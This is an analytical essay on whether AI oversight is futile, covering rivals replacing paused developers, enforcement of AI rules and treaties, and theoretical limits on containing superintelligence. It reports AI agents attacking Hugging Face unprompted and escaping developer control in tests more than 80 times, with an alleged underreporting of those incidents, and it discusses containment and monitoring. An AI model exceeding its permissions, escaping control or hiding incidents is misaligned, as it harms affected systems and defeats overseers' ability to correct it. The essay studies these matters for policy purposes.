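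| All closed-model developers | Open-weight developers | 4 months (Epoch AI, average for 2026) | 4 months | 0.33 |
| All closed-model developers, cyber skills only | Open-weight developers | 6 to 7 months (Barry) | 6 months | 0 |

A single American company is nearly right that pausing alone would be futile because its rivals would go ahead. But this is an argument for a common rule and a poor reason to oppose a law, since a law that binds its American competitors would stop the companies most likely to take its place. The relevant lead would then be the one over China, which is at least several times longer than the company's lead over its American rivals.

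### Amodei in January and February

Amodei made both the company version and the country version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed on 26 January, the day it came out. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. If one company declined to build it, he wrote, competitors would finish "nearly as fast". Even if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a real means of enforcement.

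By saying "nearly", Amodei allows for some delay. He also argued that if democracies denied their rivals chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, they would gain a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while a common legal framework restrained their own companies. So even in January he did not think all oversight was futile. He then complained that American policymakers had rejected most of these proposals because there was so much money to be made. That complaint is about whether a rule will pass and has no bearing on whether it would work.

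In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei's essay took the danger seriously and then essentially affirmed Anthropic's commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. He also quoted the essay's remark that believing doom is inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Amodei did not apply the same suspicion to his own belief that nobody could slow AI down.

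In February Anthropic used the company version of this argument to drop a commitment from its own safety policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and those that had stopped would be less able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic still promised to delay its work if it was leading the field and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

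The timing formula supports part of this reasoning. A company with no lead cannot delay the frontier by pausing, so it makes some sense to promise a pause only when ahead. But when the lead changes hands every two weeks, a company can nearly always find a reason to think the condition isn't met. Chris Painter, of the evaluation organisation METR, warned in the same TIME article that without fixed thresholds the danger could build gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

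Anthropic's argument also assumes that its rivals would behave the same way whatever it did. A leading company that publicly stopped because it could not make its next model safe would be giving governments and competitors a warning they might not otherwise believe. It is hard to know whether they would act on it, since no frontier developer has tried this, but a replacement rate calculated from ordinary competition leaves out this possible effect. If nobody followed, though, the company would lose money, researchers and influence, and the work it gave up would go to companies it trusted less.

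### What had changed by September

In June Amodei was still worried about slow legislation, writing that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress might take to act. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training.

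Two developments had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved no better could take over computers across the internet.

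He also argued that delay had become more useful. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he had wondered what anyone would do with the time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so there was little to study. By 2026, he said, newer models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

All of this is about the danger, and it makes each month of delay more valuable, but it does not show that rivals have become less likely to press ahead if others hold back. A supporter of the January essay could accept the whole account of the Hugging Face attack and still say that China would keep going. Amodei himself still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first.

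His plan reflects this. It has three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what others did. That step does not require Anthropic to slow down, so it leaves little development undone for competitors to do instead. The second step slows development, but Amodei said parts of it would be legally difficult and would need government support.

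The expected behaviour of American rivals did change, though mostly after the essay appeared. Within days, the Atlantic Council had asked experts, in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), to assess new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call for pacing, and by November a White House accord was recommending industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Public support is easy for a chief executive to give, and none of this proves that a company would give up a profitable release. But it counts against the view that competitors would never even discuss slowing down. The January essay treated their behaviour as fixed, yet a few months later one of them influenced it by calling for pacing.

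### Whether America can afford to spend its lead

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Under the timing formula, American companies acting without China could gain about three months by Raschka's measure, or eight by CAISI's. To gain a year or two, they would need a longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes this objection for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", and that an international agreement is therefore probably required. This futility argument applies only to the goal of making the risk very small. A three-month delay would do little towards that goal if the underlying scientific problem needs a decade, but it could be enough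 to fix a known fault in a model or to secure a laboratory against spies.

Other critics worry more about losing the race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Donald Trump on the importance of winning it. Anthropic used similar language in its scenarios for 2028, writing that America's task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage" in computing power. In Hirschman's terms, this worry about losing is a jeopardy argument, which requires the slowdown to have an effect. If a pause shorter than the lead changed nothing, it would not help China.

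In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the comparison should be of computing power, not months of research. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and would keep this advantage after a slowdown. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The gain in speed is smaller than 3.5 because not every research problem can be split into parts and worked on all at once. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese one's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

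If those figures are right, American companies are both ahead of China and moving faster, so the formula that assumes equal speeds is too pessimistic. They could slow to China's pace, roughly half their own top speed, and keep their lead indefinitely. Others would not make up the lost progress, because none of them could move faster than that.

The measured leads do not fit this very well, because a country whose research was nearly twice as fast should be pulling away. AISI found that the gap on cyberattacks had narrowed, and Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. One explanation is that followers learn from the leaders' models, which takes less work than discovering everything themselves. Another is that computing power will matter more once AI does most of the research, as Parrack expects. Parrack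 also warns that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy American models or steal them. A slowdown would give American laboratories time to improve their security, which could protect more of the lead than the slowdown would lose.

The rest of Parrack's case depends less on research speed. If China put half of its computing power into research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for running AI systems (8.5 units to 0.5). America could then use far more AI than China even if both had equally good models. Racing also brings setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it had notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. A steadier pace that avoided some of these setbacks might slow progress less than it appears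 to.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticises governments that remove safety rules in the hope of winning the race. The performance gap between American and Chinese models had fallen from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so Abiri argues that a country that gives up its safeguards gets only a brief advantage, while the dangers remain. Abiri adds that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that weak safeguards give hostile states and terrorists better tools.

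This is a good answer to anyone who promises lasting dominance in return for deregulation. It is less helpful to someone who wants one country to pause, because the short lead that makes racing unrewarding also limits how much time a lone pause can gain. Even a lead of a few months might matter a great deal if AI starts to improve itself quickly, since the lead could then grow instead of fading. Abiri's argument is strongest for rules that barely slow development, such as testing and incident reports, because they give a rival almost nothing to exploit.

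### Whether China would hold back

The country version assumes that China will not restrain itself, which is false as a general statement. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content and training data, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. Beijing imposed these rules while its companies were trying to catch up with American ones.

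But these rules mainly control what reaches the public, including political speech. They do not apply to models that are not offered to the public, so a company can train a very powerful system in private without breaking them. The rules show that the Chinese government will accept some commercial cost to keep control of AI, but they are weak evidence that it would slow the development of more capable models, which would mean giving up something it values much more.

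At least one Chinese company has also chosen to restrict its own model. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Three months later Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, and China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out such attacks. Moonshot, one of the rivals expected to "simply keep going", had given up a capability that some customers would want.

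The replacement argument also applies to Moonshot. An attacker who finds Kimi unhelpful can turn to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, which Barry ranks as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. Moonshot improved its model's coding and financial research at the same time, so it was not slowing down in general. The episode is evidence that Chinese developers will accept narrow limits on misuse, which is much easier than agreeing to fall behind.

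Governments have also taken a small step. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay. A hotline does not limit anyone's research, but it suggests that both governments see some AI accidents as a shared problem, and they can cooperate on those without either side having to risk its lead by trusting the other.

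Amodei said in January that he could not see how to convince authoritarian countries to *stop*. He may be right about that but wrong about lesser forms of restraint. Whether China would hold back may also depend on what it expects the United States to do. If each country would slow down if the other did, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and each could be racing only because it expects the other to race.

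Lifland proposes that the United States test this claim by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The timing formula gives a rough idea of how much of the American lead this would use up. If China completely ignored a two-month pause, a three-month lead would shrink to about one month, and a lead of two months or less would disappear. Published estimates of the lead vary too much to rule out the second case. A negotiation on this scale could easily take longer than two months, so the United States would need to decide in advance how much of its lead it was willing to give up to learn whether China would agree.

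## The claim that rules on AI cannot be enforced

Even if the United States and China agreed to slow down AI development, each would want to know whether the other was complying. People have similar doubts about national laws. Someone who calls a rule on AI unenforceable may mean that people will get around it, that the regulator will not notice when they break it, or that nobody can take back a model once its developer has released it. These claims need different evidence, because a violation that is hard to hide can still go unnoticed if the regulator never checks, and even a regulator that checks everywhere cannot delete a released model from other people's computers.

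A rule can be imperfectly enforced without being futile. Suppose a rule would prevent 100 dangerous releases a year if everyone obeyed it, but developers evade it 30 times. It still prevents the other 70. The benefit is smaller than that count suggests if the most dangerous developers evade the rule, but the rule is futile only if almost everyone who would have done the harm evades it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

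On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train the system. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the sudden ban as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' output with the change in Austria and France over the same days, so that anything affecting all three countries equally would cancel out.

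Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing finished software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. Broader measures of coding activity did not fall significantly. The difference in publishing disappeared over the next three working days.

Meanwhile Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google's 0-to-100 index of searches for VPNs (services that can hide a user's location) rose 52 points above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other European countries. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that conceals internet addresses, was about a tenth higher over the week.

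The economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output, although Italians closed slightly fewer reported software problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days. The rise in circumvention tools appears in both versions, but the halving of output does not appear in the later one, so that result should carry little weight.

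The study is decent evidence that a block on a website is easy to get around, but the search and Tor figures do not show whether anyone reached ChatGPT. Other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot and Claude, remained available, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. A programmer whose output did not fall may have switched tools or managed without one.

The use of VPNs during Italy's ChatGPT ban is much weaker evidence about rules on developers. A company with a large staff and a data centre cannot use a VPN to hide its location as a user can. Although people in Italy got around the ban from the first day, OpenAI responded to the Italian authority and addressed its privacy concerns within about four weeks, and the authority lifted the ban in late April.

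### Fines without inspectors

A New York City law on hiring software shows what happens when a regulator hardly checks for compliance. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tools for racial and gender bias. They must also post the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and examined 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 posted audits and 13 notices.

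Nobody can tell whether this apparent mass disobedience is real. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gives the software's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. An employer that has posted no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be breaking the law. The researchers could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

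The law did have penalties, of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. What it lacked was much chance of anyone imposing them. An employer that cares only about money will comply when

c < p × F,

where c is the cost of complying, p the chance of getting caught and F the fine. A year of maximum daily fines for one violation comes to $547,500. If complying costs $20,000 (an invented figure), it pays only when p is above about 3.7 percent. The city relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. Posting a bad result could also expose an employer to a discrimination lawsuit, which raises c for exactly those employers whose tools are worst.

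According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors later examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. According to a state notice reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

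The gap between 1 and 17 is good evidence against calling the law unenforceable, since better reviewers found more in documents that were already public. Finding employers that post nothing is harder and would require powers to demand information. The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. But even perfect enforcement might not reduce discrimination much, because the law requires employers to measure bias and publish the result, but not to stop using a biased tool.

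### Promises without penalties

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

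These scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, which may differ from what they had done. Apart from a commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish this information, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Some of them do little model development, so the promise to protect weights barely applied to them.

There is also no baseline, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. A high score may therefore reflect work a company would have done anyway, and a low score may still be an improvement. Wang and colleagues do identify a plain design fault, which is that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the promises. There were also no penalties for breaking them.

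So New York had fines but very little inspection, and the White House had neither. One would expect such weak enforcement to produce poor results. To show that oversight itself is futile, a critic would need a case in which companies faced real inspections and penalties and still broke the rules.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now testing whether general laws can supply the penalty. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, which his office calls "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone,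 2026) quotes a company spokesman who objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

The penalty in California's lawsuit against OpenAI could be trivial for the company or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation by both, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It is asking for court orders to change the company's practices, and these orders may matter more than the fines.

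Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, although it had told the public about only 27 of these cases. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. If the allegation is accurate, officials with legal powers can discover a good deal about what happens inside a frontier developer. But they began investigating only after OpenAI itself had announced an attack, so the case is weaker evidence that they would have found a problem the company kept quiet.

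No court has ruled yet, and a win for California would still leave gaps. A lawsuit works only against a defendant whom the courts can reach and who can pay for the damage. OpenAI meets both conditions for most kinds of harm, but an anonymous criminal using a downloaded model does not, and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Liability can prevent such a catastrophe only if the threat of lawsuits over smaller harms makes developers more careful beforehand.

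### Chips, smuggling and copying

Export controls act earlier, by limiting what a developer can buy. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are a promising target for controls because they are much harder to copy than software.

Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, which is consistent with the export controls working. But American companies also spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones, and nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls. The ratio therefore gives an upper limit on the controls' effect, which may be smaller.

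Some chips do seem to get through. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an allegation by the American science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. Access does not prove smuggling, since a company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad, and it does not show how many chips escaped the controls. If a control was meant to withhold a million chips and smugglers delivered 150,000 of them, it would still withhold 85 percent, and r in the replacement argument would be 0.15.

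Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Distillation is another way around chip controls because it needs less computing power than original research. Stopping it requires controlling who can use the leading models and what those models will answer.

The Decoder suggests that such control may have worked for one skill. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so any answers Moonshot collected would have contained little such help. That would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but trailed badly at exploiting software flaws. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that Moonshot had put more effort into coding and office work. The weakness did not last long.

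### Models that nobody can recall

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training after the model scored 90.5 percent on a hacking test, up from 33 percent for its predecessor. The model then scored 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, links the decision to limit the model to growing fears that more autonomous AI could "turbocharge hacking".

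The removal roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over the earlier model. An attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success may hardly notice the difference. Once the weights are public, someone with enough skill and money could also train the model on the missing material.

Moonshot had to act before publishing the weights because it would have lost control of them afterwards. People can copy published weights onto any number of computers, and no developer or government can find every copy. A licence still has some force against businesses that fear a lawsuit, but a criminal running the model privately will ignore it. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to make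 a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built a broader case on this difficulty. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, they argue against nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and many organisations share their code, data and methods.
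2. States and rich organisations can afford to train such models, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else.
3. Malicious actors can ignore licensing rules, so governments would need ever more intrusive enforcement and unprecedented international cooperation.
4. If only a few companies have powerful AI, one flaw in a widely used model, or one leak of its weights, can do great damage.

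The first three steps are a futility argument, and the fourth is a perversity argument. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm wherever it comes from. For cyberattacks this includes rewards for reporting software flaws, faster repairs, and AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological weapons it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They point out that for years software tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

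The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sharpened the argument. It argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The paper accepts chip controls as a modest way to preserve a national lead but considers them far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities out of general reach, since open-weight models are only months behind. To keep those capabilities out of reach, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones.

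The argument is convincing against trying to permanently contain abilities that many developers can already reproduce. It is less convincing about the newest models, because training them still takes a very large number of advanced chips, which are a bottleneck, though a looser one than uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and that limits on access might help in the short run. Even a few months of delay would be useful if hospitals used the time to repair their software.

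Resilience also has an enforcement problem, because it requires useful action from legislators, several government agencies and thousands of badly funded institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is not known for coordinating this sort of work. A sceptic could say that hospitals will never do their part, just as others say that developers will never obey restrictions. Resilience and restrictions are also less opposed than the essays imply, since resilience takes time to build and restrictions can provide some of that time.

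They do conflict over cases like Moonshot's. Narayanan and Kapoor count the removal of dangerous skills from a model as a nonproliferation measure, and they think such measures usually weaken resilience. Removing these skills takes them away from security teams testing their own networks as well as from intruders. Whether Moonshot's cut was worthwhile therefore depends on which group relies more on open-weight models for this work, which a single test score cannot show.

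### Checking an agreement between states

A treaty to limit AI would be harder to enforce than a national law, because no court or police force has authority over the countries that sign it. Each country would have to verify what the others were doing, as countries already do when they use seismometers to detect nuclear tests. An inspector cannot detect a training run from the other side of the world, but the largest runs need many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

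Verification could therefore start with a count. Factories would record the serial number of every advanced chip, owners would declare where each one was, and inspectors would check a random sample. If a share m of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − m)^n.

If a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, inspectors who check 300 serial numbers have a 95 percent chance of discovering this. If only 100 chips are missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The method is fairly cheap, but it only works for chips on the register, which would not include chips sold before it began, smuggled past it or made in an undeclared factory.

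How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on the size of the training run that the treaty forbids. If the limit were one million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day), a cheat with 1,000 hidden chips would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to reach it. If better methods let the same chips train an equally capable model with a tenth of the work, the cheat would need only 100 days. The limit would therefore have to fall as methods improved, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to the surveillance of data centres in general. It is their best argument against a treaty meant to last for decades, but it is much weaker against one meant to last for two or three years.

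Counting chips also does not reveal whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same hardware can do both. Inspectors could compare a site's electricity use and network traffic with the work its owner declared. They could also ask the developer to save copies of a model at intervals during training, and could then repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether they get the same result. To catch secret projects, they would have to account for nearly all of the site's computing time, since a developer could declare one training run accurately and omit another.

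Governments would find this hard to accept because repeating part of a training run exposes data and methods that companies want to keep from competitors, and some of the chips may be doing military work. Equipment that confirms a declaration without revealing anything else would help, but the side that did not build it would also have to trust it.

Outside evaluators could check the finished models. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 between its launch on 16 July 2026 and the planned release of its weights by 27 July, so foreign officials can learn a lot about a Chinese model in under two weeks. They didn't need a treaty to do this because Moonshot had already put the model on sale. But they had no power to delay the release of the weights, and Moonshot released them despite the weak safeguards the evaluators had found. A treaty would have to give evaluators access to models that companies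 keep private, and set out what happens when a model fails.

The steps governments and companies have discussed so far fall well short of this. Evaluators inside American companies would reassure Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to believe their reports unless it had helped choose the evaluators. The proposed hotline for AI incidents would depend on each country reporting its own failures, which may be unreliable, since OpenAI has 27 public incidents while California alleges 80.

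Detecting violations quickly may be the hardest requirement. Verification can miss some violations, but it must catch a serious one early enough for the other side to respond. When the leading countries are months apart, a secret project could change who is ahead before an annual inspection found it. Inspectors would need either to be stationed permanently at the largest sites or to have the right to visit at a few days' notice.

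## The claim that people cannot oversee advanced AI at all

Some people argue that overseeing advanced AI is impossible because nobody can predict or control a system much more capable than themselves. Unlike the arguments about rivals and enforcement, this one could hold even if every government and company cooperated and inspectors had access to every data centre.

### The halting problem

The best-known version is a mathematical proof. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s.

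Some computer programs finish, such as one that prints a single sentence, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. It can be hard to tell whether a complicated program will finish, and watching it run is not a reliable test, because a program still running after a year may stop tomorrow. Turing asked whether a single checker could correctly determine, for every program, whether it would finish.

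If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run for ever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect checker for harm would break this rule:

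1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T that has no connection to the outside world and so cannot hurt anyone. Write a new program that runs T and then, once T has finished, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T finishes. If T runs for ever, the harmful part never starts.
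4. Ask the harm checker about the new program. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that T runs for ever.
5. The harm checker has therefore solved the halting problem for T, and the same trick works for every other program. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

The proof is sound. To apply it to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Checking the machine would then be at least as hard as checking every program.

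### What the proof leaves possible

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the proof rules out a checker that works on every program, whereas engineers want to check particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Researchers have also proved that particular programs, including an operating system, behave as intended.

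Among very simple programs of a given size, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify the busy beaver for every size, but it can be identified for some sizes. In the original paper, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 programs of one small size remained unresolved, because nobody had proved that they ran for ever. In 2024 an online group of amateur and professional researchers settled every remaining case of that size.

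The proof also depends on a demanding definition of containment, in which a control strategy must block the machine whenever it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. Under the theorem, a cautious regulator could still use a checker that approves only what it can verify, although this would reject some harmless programs. A government could also ban a system that nobody knows how to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. This may be right, but it is an engineering judgement that the theorem does not prove. CSER answers that people could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. That would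 be a serious loss, because companies buy AI agents in large part to write and run new code. It might be more practical to let an agent run its code but limit which files and networks the code can reach.

The claim has also become more modest over time. In a 2016 draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the published version, they limited the claim to "total containment" and added that in the best case people would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". The press release made a stronger claim in its headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. An arbitrarily small error rate would be an excellent result for any regulator, but neither side has shown that anyone can get close to it with a superintelligence. CSER itself accepts that complex programs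 can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable. He relies on evidence from several fields rather than one theorem, and says it indicates that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. He had written earlier that an AI should never leave its confinement "regardless of circumstances".

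Part of his case is that control and safety conflict. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a motorway, one that interprets the order sensibly will wait for a safe place, and one that understands the passenger better still may drive on to a rest stop. Each version is more helpful than the last but leaves more of the decision to the car. At the extreme, the car decides where the passenger ought to go without asking.

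This trade-off is real, but it does not show that every compromise is bad. People already give doctors and pilots considerable discretion while keeping the power to dismiss them. Yampolskiy would reply that nobody could dismiss a superintelligence that resisted, but that is the claim he needs to establish. The lack of a known solution is a good reason to make developers prove their systems safe before building them, but it is not evidence that no solution exists.

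Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that American safety standards for other dangerous technologies set a maximum failure rate above zero. For nuclear reactors, the limit is one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. If people accept imperfect control of reactors, then showing that they cannot fully control AI does not by itself show that controlling it is futile.

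But an escaped superintelligence might be impossible to recapture, and small risks add up. If people must pass a test of control every so often, and each test carries a chance p of permanent failure, then the chance that they are still in control after n tests is

(1 − p)^n.

If there is one test a month and a 1 percent chance, p, of losing control at each test, the chance of still being in control falls to half in under six years. If p is 0.01 percent, it takes about 578 years to fall that far. Yampolskiy's pessimism is reasonable if p is large and cannot be reduced, but nobody has measured p for a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues collect estimates of the overall chance of losing control. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible, Amodei puts it at 10 to 20 percent, and some estimates are higher.

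### What happens when people check machines

The evidence about ordinary human reviewers is much better. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the reviewer's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies call for.

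One problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check its output less carefully. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also overrule machines when they shouldn't. American judges frequently rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

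Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that an algorithm is right in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer who corrects three of its five mistakes but also overturns ten of its correct decisions lowers accuracy from 95 to 88 percent.

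These findings count against laws that simply add a person to the process, but they do not show that people cannot oversee AI. Green gathers results from many settings without combining them into one estimate, and some of those results are more encouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's answer can also help.

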